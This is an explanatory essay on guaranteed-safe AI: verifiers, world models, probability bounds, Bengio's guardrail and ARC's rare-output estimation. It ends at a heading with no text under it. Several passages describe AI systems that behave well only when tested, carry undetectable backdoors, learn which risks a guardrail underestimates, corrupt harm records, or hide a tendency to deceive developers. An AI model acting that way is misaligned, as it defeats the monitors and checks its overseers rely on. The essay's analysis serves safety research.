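Suppose a delivery robot on a railway platform could roll off the edge. The *world model* describes mathematically what happens when the robot acts. In this example, each step takes it one pace away from the edge with probability 2/3 and, because of wind and worn wheels, one pace towards the edge with probability 1/3. The *safety specification* defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, here those in which the robot never goes over the edge. The *verifier* establishes how well the robot meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Without a world model, a verifier could check only the commands that the robot's software issues, not whether the robot falls.

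An appendix to the 2024 paper gives a formal version:

- A *policy* π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- A *world model* m takes a state of the world and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system observes. The set may have just one member.
- A *specification* ψ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1.
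- A *verifier* V takes the same pair and computes or estimates that number. Its answer is a set of values, such as everything from 0 to 0.001.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer lies in a permissible set. For the robot, ψ(π, m) could be the probability of ever going over the edge, and the permissible set could be all probabilities up to 1%.

Taken literally, this is very loose. A verifier that answered 0 for every system would qualify, because the appendix doesn't require the answer to be correct. The definition in the main text is stricter. The verifier must supply a proof, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of danger where this is feasible. A verifier may also run forever and keep improving its answer. (The footnote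 that allows this has the sets of values growing over time, presumably a slip, since a better answer would be a smaller set.)

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI itself to be a black box, developed by any method, as long as the verifier can establish that the system, or each output it proposes, meets the specification.

A specification is easy to write for a platform edge but hard to write for "harm". As a starting point, a second appendix says that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a similar example: an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Somebody still has to choose the default and decide how bad each outcome is.

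A specification can also use a substitute for harm that is easier to measure, but a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy the substitute may find harmful ones. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues think a specification for a capable planner may have to be very accurate. They also require the number to have a maximum, so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and has no reason to push further.

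### From tests to sound bounds

Verifiers differ in how much they establish. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, first improvised, then standardised, then generated at random from templates |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that make the system fail, which at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
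| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, which at level 7 starts where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much the search has covered so far |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Suppose a system has a million possible inputs. A level 6 verifier will eventually reach all of them, but someone who stops it after a week may not know whether it has reached nearly all of them or hardly any. The theorems about logical inductors have the same weakness, since they guarantee good behaviour in the limit without bounding how long it takes.

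At level 8, the person who stops the search knows that it has covered, say, 990,000 inputs and found no failure. This is much more useful, but it does not show that the probability of failure is at most 1%. The remaining 10,000 inputs might be the ones that users send most often, or an attacker might look for them. Turning coverage into a bound on probability requires a model of which inputs the system will receive.

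A level 9 verifier directly bounds the probability of failure, relative to the world model. An ordinary formal proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which the bound is 0. Such a proof may be too long for anyone to read, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check it, so people need to understand only the checker.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. But its definition of "guaranteed safe" also allows asymptotic guarantees, and even estimates of a bound that converge only with more computation. So a system can meet the definition without anyone having a sound bound on the probability that it will do harm.

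The robot shows how a level 9 bound can work without following every possible future. Give each position a score of (1/2)ᵏ, where *k* is the number of paces to the edge. The score is 1 at the edge and 1/1,024 ten paces away. After one step, its average value is

(1/3) × (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ + (2/3) × (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹ = (1/2)ᵏ,

which is exactly what it was before. Now imagine a ticket that is always worth the current score. Its expected value never rises, and it is worth $1 if the robot reaches the edge. A robot that starts ten paces away therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever falling, or about 0.1%, however long it runs.

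Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a supermartingale. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme funds work by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates. Finding a suitable score for a realistic system is hard, but checking one is much easier, so Ammann hopes to train neural networks to find the certificates and have a small, trusted program check them.

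### Where the probabilities come from

The robot's one-in-three chance of drifting towards the edge is part of the modelled world. If its software sometimes chooses actions at random, the verifier can treat that randomness in the same way.

The engineers may also be unsure which model is right. Suppose they think it 90% likely that the chance of drifting towards the edge is 1/3, and 10% likely that worn wheels have raised it to 40%. For the 40% model, the same kind of certificate gives a limit of (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Weighting the two limits by the engineers' confidence gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1.7%, or about 0.26%. The weights describe the engineers' beliefs, not how often anything happens on the platform.

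Sometimes nobody has good grounds for any weights. For example, passengers might crowd the robot towards the edge, and perhaps no one can say how likely this is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The world model can then return a set of distributions, and a conservative verifier gives a bound that holds for all of them. If the set contains the two drift rates above, the bound is 1.7%, the figure for the worse of the two. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, because a readable model that predicts people accurately may be impossible to build.

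The permissible limit is a choice society makes, not an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to set it through collective deliberation, for example by deciding how many accidents of each size are acceptable per year. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark goes further and proposes making it illegal to develop artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell drugs without them.

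If the robot's limit is 1%, it passes when the engineers average over the two models and fails when they use the worst case. The verifier's proof may be correct in both cases. No theorem can settle whether the engineers' 90% is reliable enough to use, so somebody has to make that judgment.

A verifier that relies on random sampling adds its own risk, because an unlucky sample can make its answer wrong. Its operators would have to include this risk in the total.

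### A bound for a thousand actions

Suppose a system will take 1,000 actions, and the verifier has proved that, in the world model, each action has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of violating the specification.

1. The probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1%. This step doesn't assume that the violations are independent. If some of them tend to happen together, the sum counts the same futures more than once, which only makes it larger than necessary.
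2. The model may also be wrong. Suppose it has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong at each step. By the same addition, the probability that it goes wrong at any of the 1,000 steps is at most 1%.
3. A violation in the real world can happen only if the model has gone wrong at some point or if the system violates the specification while the model is still right. The total probability is therefore at most 1% + 1% = 2%.

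Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler version in a footnote. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With the numbers above, this bound is 99.005%.

For a million actions, the sum in step 1 is 1,000%, so the bound is useless. Keeping it at 1% would require a limit of 1 in 10⁸ for each action, and Yudkowsky wanted proofs about self-rewriting programs because of the same figure. The robot's certificate avoids this problem because the robot drifts away from the edge, which makes later falls less and less likely, so the chances do not simply accumulate.

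Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each period is easier to verify, but a thousand periods with a 2% risk each add up to a very large risk, unless the engineers use what they learn in each period to improve the model or the system.

The two 1 in 100,000 figures also need different kinds of support. The verifier proved the first from the model. The second is a claim about the model's accuracy, which no proof inside the model can establish. Supporting it with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 300,000 steps in which the model was right every time, in conditions like those the system will face. The method therefore still requires testing, but engineers would be testing the model, which they can reuse for other systems.

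### A proof about a probability

In the example, the verifier proves the sentence "in this model, the probability of a violation is at most 1%". The probability is part of the sentence's content, and the sentence is a theorem like any other.

A logical inductor would instead assign that sentence a probability, perhaps 80% if nobody has found a proof yet. The 80% confidence and the 1% limit measure different things, and someone could reasonably hold both.

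Different evidence bears on the probability bound and on a logical inductor's price. If the robot rolls off the platform on its first day, the theorem is still true of the model, and the engineers have to ask whether the model was wrong or they were unlucky. The price can change through computation, without any new observations.

Logical omniscience, which made ordinary probability theory unusable for unproved claims, causes no difficulty in a world model, because the model assigns probabilities to events such as falls and collisions and doesn't have to represent uncertainty about arithmetic. The people and machines using the model have limited time, which makes the bounds they prove looser. For example, the true probability in the model might be 0.001% while the best bound anyone has proved is 1%. That bound is sound but overstates the danger a thousandfold, so a safe system may fail to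 get approval. If nobody can prove a useful bound, the verifier can only estimate the probability and must again deal with uncertainty about mathematics.

### Whether anyone can build the model

A bound depends on an accurate enough world model, and it can be sensitive to errors in that model. In the robot example, raising the chance of drifting towards the edge from 1/3 to 40% multiplies the bound by about 18. At 50%, the robot is certain to fall eventually, but nothing in the original proof of the 0.1% bound indicates this.

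Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where the assumptions stay implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. The levels in between include black-box simulators, models that experts have fully audited, and models formally proven to follow from the laws of physics. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. An AI that gives advice to the public is harder to model, because its effects depend on what people do with the advice.

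The paper considers the objection that the world is too complex for an adequate model even in principle, and gives three replies.

A model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. But the resulting bound may be too weak to use, such as 40%. This approach also covers only the doubts that the modellers have thought of. For example, a guarantee based on a set of possible passenger behaviours gives no protection against a behaviour missing from the set.

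Another reply is that the AI systems people fear most are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but safety is harder to predict than the success of one plan. A burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, while proving a building secure requires modeling every door and window. A dangerous system could also correct its plan as it went, and its knowledge might be in a form that no human could audit.

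They also reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They are right, and explicit assumptions are an advantage because a regulator can dispute them. But this does not show that anyone can write down enough assumptions to get a useful bound. Other approaches may rely on assumptions that are easier to check, or may offer weaker assurances.

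The paper proposes a monitor that would check for errors while the system is running by comparing observations with the model's predictions. If they disagree, the monitor would hand control to a trustworthy backup. This helps if the disagreement appears before the harm occurs.

### Dickson's critique and the answers to it

The most detailed criticism came a few months later in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no existing machine, with or without AI, comes with a proof about its behaviour in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out certain faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the tool did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions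 have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for some 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson thought the threats people worry about most would be harder still. He argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Nobody could measure a body's starting state in enough detail either. Google researchers had just finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Dickson also expected advances in AI to come too late to remove these obstacles.

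A commenter replied that the post's criticism of some of the stronger claims by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro was reasonable, if uncharitable, but that the post treated the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as the same thing. Dickson had asked for a proof that any given DNA is harmless, whereas the 2024 paper mentions DNA synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". That guarantee would not require simulating a body. A machine that rejects every sequence resembling an entry on a list needs only the list and a definition of resemblance. It can reject many harmless sequences and still meet its specification.

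The commenter is right about that passage, but the paper also contains the broader idea that Dickson attacked. One of its examples is a "bioengineering agent" that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to check whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. A list of known pathogens would not be enough, since the danger could come from a new one. Dickson's objection is strong against this broader idea, though weak against the narrow one.

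Dickson also overstated what his opponents were promising. He wrote that they mostly expect proofs of a 0% failure rate, and that their claims would be much more reasonable if they wanted only rough estimates. But the 2024 definition explicitly allows limits above zero. A sound bound of 1% guarantees that the 1% follows from stated assumptions, which is more than a rough estimate but not a guarantee about the physical world. Dickson's main point still holds, because the assumptions need support, and engineers would get most of it from past experience, as they do now.

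Some supporters of formal methods share part of his scepticism. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he was not against verification and valued a portfolio of approaches, but had seen many papers that substantially overclaim. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio. They expect partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote off-switches, to be useful even if the most ambitious proposals fail.

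### What changed by 2026

Proofs about software have become much faster to produce since Dickson wrote. Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The agents first wrote formal definitions of how the processor's instructions, memory and system calls work. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, on the protocol's mathematics and another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program behaves as specified. They flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. The project took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report. Earlier projects of this kind took years.

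This work has all three parts of guaranteed-safe AI. The processor definitions serve as the world model, the protocol's requirements as the specification, and Lean's checker as the verifier. Relative to the model, the bound on the probability of violating the specification is 0. The proof covers parts of the protocol, not the whole app. The model includes only instructions and memory, so it presumably leaves out an attacker who measures a phone's power consumption. The proof failed, as it should, on older versions of Signal with known flaws.

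For finding proofs, this is evidence against Dickson's expectation that AI would not help in time. It provides almost no evidence about modelling viruses or voters, because a processor is an unusually favourable case, built by its designers to follow written rules.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards such cases. The £59 million programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an output through once it has been verified. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA had mentioned energy networks,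 clinical trials and telecommunications in its call for those projects.

ARIA had also set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need. It cancelled this plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so models would probably gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. The money went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

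ARIA next dropped the planned second round for systems that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. It had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but now considered that assumption false. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient.

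ARIA then invited teams to verify critical software or to attack software that others had verified. According to the essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, it was offering £20 million for work in eight-week sprints. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects that share £22 million, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026), ARIA says formal methods deliver "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification".

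Such proofs usually aim for a bound of 0 in a model with no randomness. Bounds that account for random events and several possible models are harder, and remain part of the programme's theory and tooling. Ammann still wants a common language for models that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and names energy, transport and medical devices as later applications if the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

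## When the probability of harm is too hard to compute

The delivery robot's bound took one line of algebra because the robot and its surroundings were simple. Suppose a neural network with billions of parameters steers the robot, and the world model is a detailed simulator of the platform. The probability of a fall is still a definite number. If each run of the simulator uses 1,000 random bits, the probability is the number of bit strings that lead to a fall, divided by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The engineers have the network's parameters, the simulator's code and the specification, so no observation could tell them more about this number. But they can't try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, so they don't know it.

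This is logical uncertainty, like not knowing a distant digit of π. The engineers may also be unsure whether the simulator describes the real platform, which is empirical uncertainty. But once they fix a policy, a model and a specification, any remaining uncertainty about the probability of harm in the model is logical.

### A verifier that never finishes

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by letting a verifier run forever and keep improving its answer. Even with the slip in their footnote corrected, so that the range of values narrows over time, the rule doesn't guarantee that any of the answers is correct, because a verifier that returns "exactly 0" every day satisfies it.

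The footnote also needs to require that each day's range contain the true value. Someone could then stop the verifier on any day and use the top of the range as a sound upper bound. The earlier example of searching through a million inputs works this way if all the inputs are equally likely. If three of the first 990,000 inputs fail, then between 3 and 10,003 fail in total, so the probability of failure is between 0.0003% and 1.0003%, and further checking can only shrink that range.

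For a language model, the range would hardly shrink. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible prompts of 30 tokens. If all were equally likely and a verifier checked the first trillion without finding a failure, the upper limit would still round to 100% at a hundred decimal places.

Random testing does much better, but its limits can be wrong. After enough runs without a failure, testers can claim a limit with 95% confidence, assuming they chose the number of runs in advance. If they instead recalculate the limit every evening and stop as soon as it looks acceptable, they have more than a 5% chance of stopping on a wrong limit, unless they use a method whose 95% confidence holds across all the evenings together.

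A verifier might also guarantee only that its estimates eventually become accurate. For the simulator with 1,000 random bits, this takes at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, because trying every string gives the exact answer. If the specification covers an unlimited future, there may be no computable limit on how long it takes, as with logical inductors. In either case, the guarantee doesn't bound the error in the current estimate. Anyone who has to approve or reject a system now would need other evidence, such as the method's record on similar problems with known answers.

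### Letting the most cautious plausible theory decide

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from empirical uncertainty about which theory of the world is right. They derive a bound on the probability of harm that holds at every moment, with a stated confidence. They propose a guardrail that checks each action an AI proposes and blocks it if the bound is too high.

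They compare the candidate theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates and the one who is right is in the minority, the average can badly understate the danger. The most pessimistic member's estimate is never lower than the right member's. But if the committee includes every conceivable theory, then for any action, some member will predict disaster, so the guardrail has to leave out theories that fit the evidence poorly. It measures fit by a theory's posterior, its probability after updating on the observations with Bayes' theorem.

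Their simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, and uses the theory with the largest product. For example:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0.002 |
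| C | 10% | 30% | 0.03 |

The guardrail would use C's figure of 30%, although the average over the three theories is only about 3.3%. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, this cautious theory gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true theory's. By then the true theory has the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior multiplied by its probability of harm is still at least as large as the same product for the true theory, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

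The theorem doesn't specify how much is "enough". Suppose C predicts certain harm but has a posterior of only 0.1%, while B still has a posterior of 20% and gives harm a probability of 1%. Multiplying posterior by harm probability gives 0.001 for C and 0.002 for B, so the guardrail uses B's figure of 1%, even though harm is certain if C is the true theory.

Their stronger result doesn't need independent observations and holds from the first observation. Like the robot's certificate, it uses a supermartingale, here 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. The expected value of this quantity never rises while the data come from the true theory. So the probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior (its probability before any observations) is at most δ. If the prior was 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below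 1 in 20,000.

The guardrail therefore makes a list of theories with large enough posteriors and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. To make the list, it ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the guardrail never underestimates the probability that an action causes harm.

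Someone whose verifier never finishes would want this guarantee, but it assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. Setting α properly also requires a lower bound on the true theory's prior, which may be unknown. Suppose the prior halves with every bit of a theory's description and the true theory takes 100 bits to write down. For δ = 5%, α must then be below about 4 × 10⁻³², and any theory with a posterior of at least α can block an action. A realistic theory of the world would presumably need far more than 100 bits.

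Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers, and ten hidden binary digits determine how much each lever pays on average. The digits allow 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly. The game lasts 25 rounds unless a payout above a set threshold makes the machine explode, which ends the game early.

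When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent died often. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. The theorem guarantees nothing in this game once α is above 1/1,024. With large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk from levers that had a 50% chance of exploding.

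The agent often died when a guardrail allowed a 10% risk of death per action, even if the guardrail used the true theory. If every action carried that risk, the agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds.

### What approximation does to the bound

In the game, the computer knew exactly what every theory implied. In a realistic setting, logical uncertainty would affect two calculations. Calculating a theory's posterior requires knowing how well it predicted all the data so far, and calculating an action's risk requires working out what the theory implies about the action's consequences. Either calculation could be as hard as finding the probability of a fall in the detailed simulator. Bayes' theorem assumes logical omniscience, so it treats both results as already known.

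Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate these quantities. They describe the effect of the networks' errors as an open problem and note that the list of plausible theories is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. Suppose a theory needs a posterior of about 1 in 20,000 to stay on the list. The true theory's posterior is 1 in 10,000, but the network estimates it as 1 in 100,000. An error this small would hardly change an average, but it removes the true theory from the list, so the guarantee no longer applies. An agent that proposes many actions might also learn which risks the network underestimates.

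Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such estimates should approach the true posterior as the network gets larger or trains for longer. But the bound would then hold only eventually, not at every moment as before. Restoring the original bound would require a proven limit on the network's error.

The guardrail also depends on the records it uses to learn about harm. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, another describes when the records show harm, and they agree about everything else. While the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two theories. If α is small enough, both will very probably stay on the list. The guardrail can then block an action that would corrupt the records, if the first theory counts that corruption as harm. An average over theories might give the first theory too little weight to block the action.

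Bengio's longer-term plan is a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and could act as a guardrail for systems that do. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Four of the seven researchers behind the harm bound list LawZero as an affiliation. They suggest replacing complete theories of the world with partial explanations, much as people imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong. The system would also interpret statements in ordinary language, and treat the ambiguity of a word such as "harm" as uncertainty over several precise meanings. Using partial explanations might make the calculation manageable, but the existing theorems are about complete theories, so researchers would have to prove new bounds for partial explanations.

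### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, works directly on the logical part of the problem. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the approach in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). An estimator treats two events with no known connection as independent, and revises its estimate if someone points out a connection.

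Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about 1 value of *n* in 191. Some connections are easy to find:

1. If *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2. This doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95.
2. Independence implies that neither number is divisible by 3 in 4/9 of cases, but the true share is 1/3. The estimate falls by a quarter, to about 1 in 127.
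3. The same correction for divisibility by 5 brings it to about 1 in 136.

Including all further primes brings the estimate to about 1 in 145. The same method predicts about 8,248 twin prime pairs below one million, and the actual count is 8,169. But nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a heuristic estimator for the probability that a neural network will behave harmfully. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a detector counts an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this directly, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs.

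But suppose one rare phrase in the input triggers all three conditions. The probability of catastrophe is then one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The same three probabilities give a sound upper bound of one in a million, because all three conditions can't hold together more often than any one of them does. The heuristic estimate is far more informative than the bound if the conditions are independent, but far too low if they aren't.

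*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's programme, acknowledges that a heuristic estimator "could have terrible performance" in particular cases. ARC's working assumption is that any large failure has a structural cause, and that an estimator would correct itself if given a description of that cause. For the three conditions, the cause is the trigger phrase. The account describes the probabilities as the best guesses of a smart gambler with limited computing power, who would give a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of π is even. These probabilities are credences about mathematical facts, like a logical inductor's prices.

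ARC also wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", meaning they should never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a program takes *n* bits and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for its average output. A mechanistic estimator that started with an estimate of 0, and has no explanation for the 100 results, raises its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ. This is sensible if the network may have learned to behave well when tested. But if an output of 1 means disaster, the same rule gives a negligible probability of disaster after 100 disasters in 100 tests. ARC believes that a short explanation would exist in such a case, but the estimator can't use it until someone finds it.

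### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested these ideas on three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular unlikely token, where the model always chose the token it scored highest. The prompts came from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and each token in a prompt was drawn independently.

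To measure the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each source. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The measurements are rough at the low end, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

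Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a word appears in one prompt in 1,000 and tends to produce the target token. A tester can put it in half of all prompts, 500 times as often as normal, and count each success with that word as 1/500. One of Wu and Hilton's versions adjusts each position in the prompt separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find combinations of words.

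The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal state without finding any prompt that produces the target. The more sophisticated one uses a presumption of independence:

1. Run the model on random prompts and record the internal vector from which it calculates its final scores.
2. Split each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the prompts.
3. Treat the parts as independent, and combine every first part with every second part. From 65,536 vectors this makes about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
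4. Calculate the fraction of these for which the target token would get the highest score.

Both forms of importance sampling did better than this method, which beat the simpler extrapolation that fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. Of the two importance samplers, the one that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

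Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* as *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. The penalty is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more is reasonable for safety. But before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Nobody would have such data for a truly rare catastrophe, so the raw estimates could be much less reliable than the adjusted ones.

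Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling must find an example of the bad behaviour. For instance, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its prompt. The hash is a scrambled string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a prompt that produces a given one, but it is easy to estimate that its probability is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also much like adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them. Training it to lower an extrapolated estimate might reduce failures that no search would find.

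The experiment covered single tokens, which a developer could filter out, whereas catastrophic behaviour would more likely involve long sequences of actions. In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* addressed the same single-token problem with a new family of scoring rules and a method that splits a rare event into less rare stages. If each of nine stages has a one in ten chance given the one before, the event's probability is one in a billion, but a tester can estimate each stage from far fewer samples than the whole event would require.

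### Estimating without running the network

ARC moved on to simpler networks, for which it could prove results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose weights are random numbers. (Wilson Wu is not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 experiments.) It uses the weights of one such network to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network on any inputs.

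Wu and colleagues' method describes the inputs by summary numbers called cumulants, which include their averages and how pairs of them vary together, and works out how each layer changes these numbers. Activation functions make the distributions depart from a bell curve, so the more accurate versions of the method also track relationships among three or four neurons at a time. Wu and colleagues prove that for a network of fixed depth, their best version takes time proportional to *n*/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, where *n* is the number of neurons in a layer. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The proof requires ε to be small and the activation functions to be polynomials.

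In experiments with more common activation functions and 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method did especially well on rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000. It still outperformed all the alternatives at probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. Sampling is worse than guessing zero at those levels, because the samples almost never include the event.

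This is good evidence that estimates can beat sampling without finding a failure first. But the theorem limits only the error averaged over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network could still be too low. With a mean squared error of 10⁻¹², for example, one network in a million could have a failure probability of 0.1% and an estimate of zero. Developers also don't draw networks at random. If they train a network to make its estimated risk small, training may lead to one whose risk the estimator misses.

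Wu and colleagues say their guarantees don't extend to trained networks. They used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest treating a trained network as part structure and part randomness, and leave the details to future work.

### The missing explanations

To handle trained networks, ARC proposes giving the estimator an explanation of the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* states a conjecture called the matching sampling principle: for any set of weights, some explanation not much longer than the weights lets a mechanistic estimator match the accuracy of sampling in the same time. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, the conjecture requires accuracy across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

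An explanation might exist without anyone being able to find it. Cryptographers can plant a backdoor in a network that nobody can detect without knowing the trigger, and most of them believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes watching the network while it trains and recording structure as it forms. If this took as long as training, it would double the total time, which ARC researchers consider a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. This approach wouldn't help someone who receives only the finished weights.

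*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a further problem. An explanation of limited length has to leave out most of what a network does, but it must include any tendency to deceive the network's developers, even though this may contribute nothing to performance in training. Someone who had since returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) commented that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025. But the ARC researcher who described the programme conceded that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

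A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious programme that did more to test its assumptions. That seems right for near-term safety decisions. An estimator that had often predicted rare failures in trained networks, without being adjusted to fit known answers, would deserve some trust even without the general theory.

### Whether proof is really out of reach

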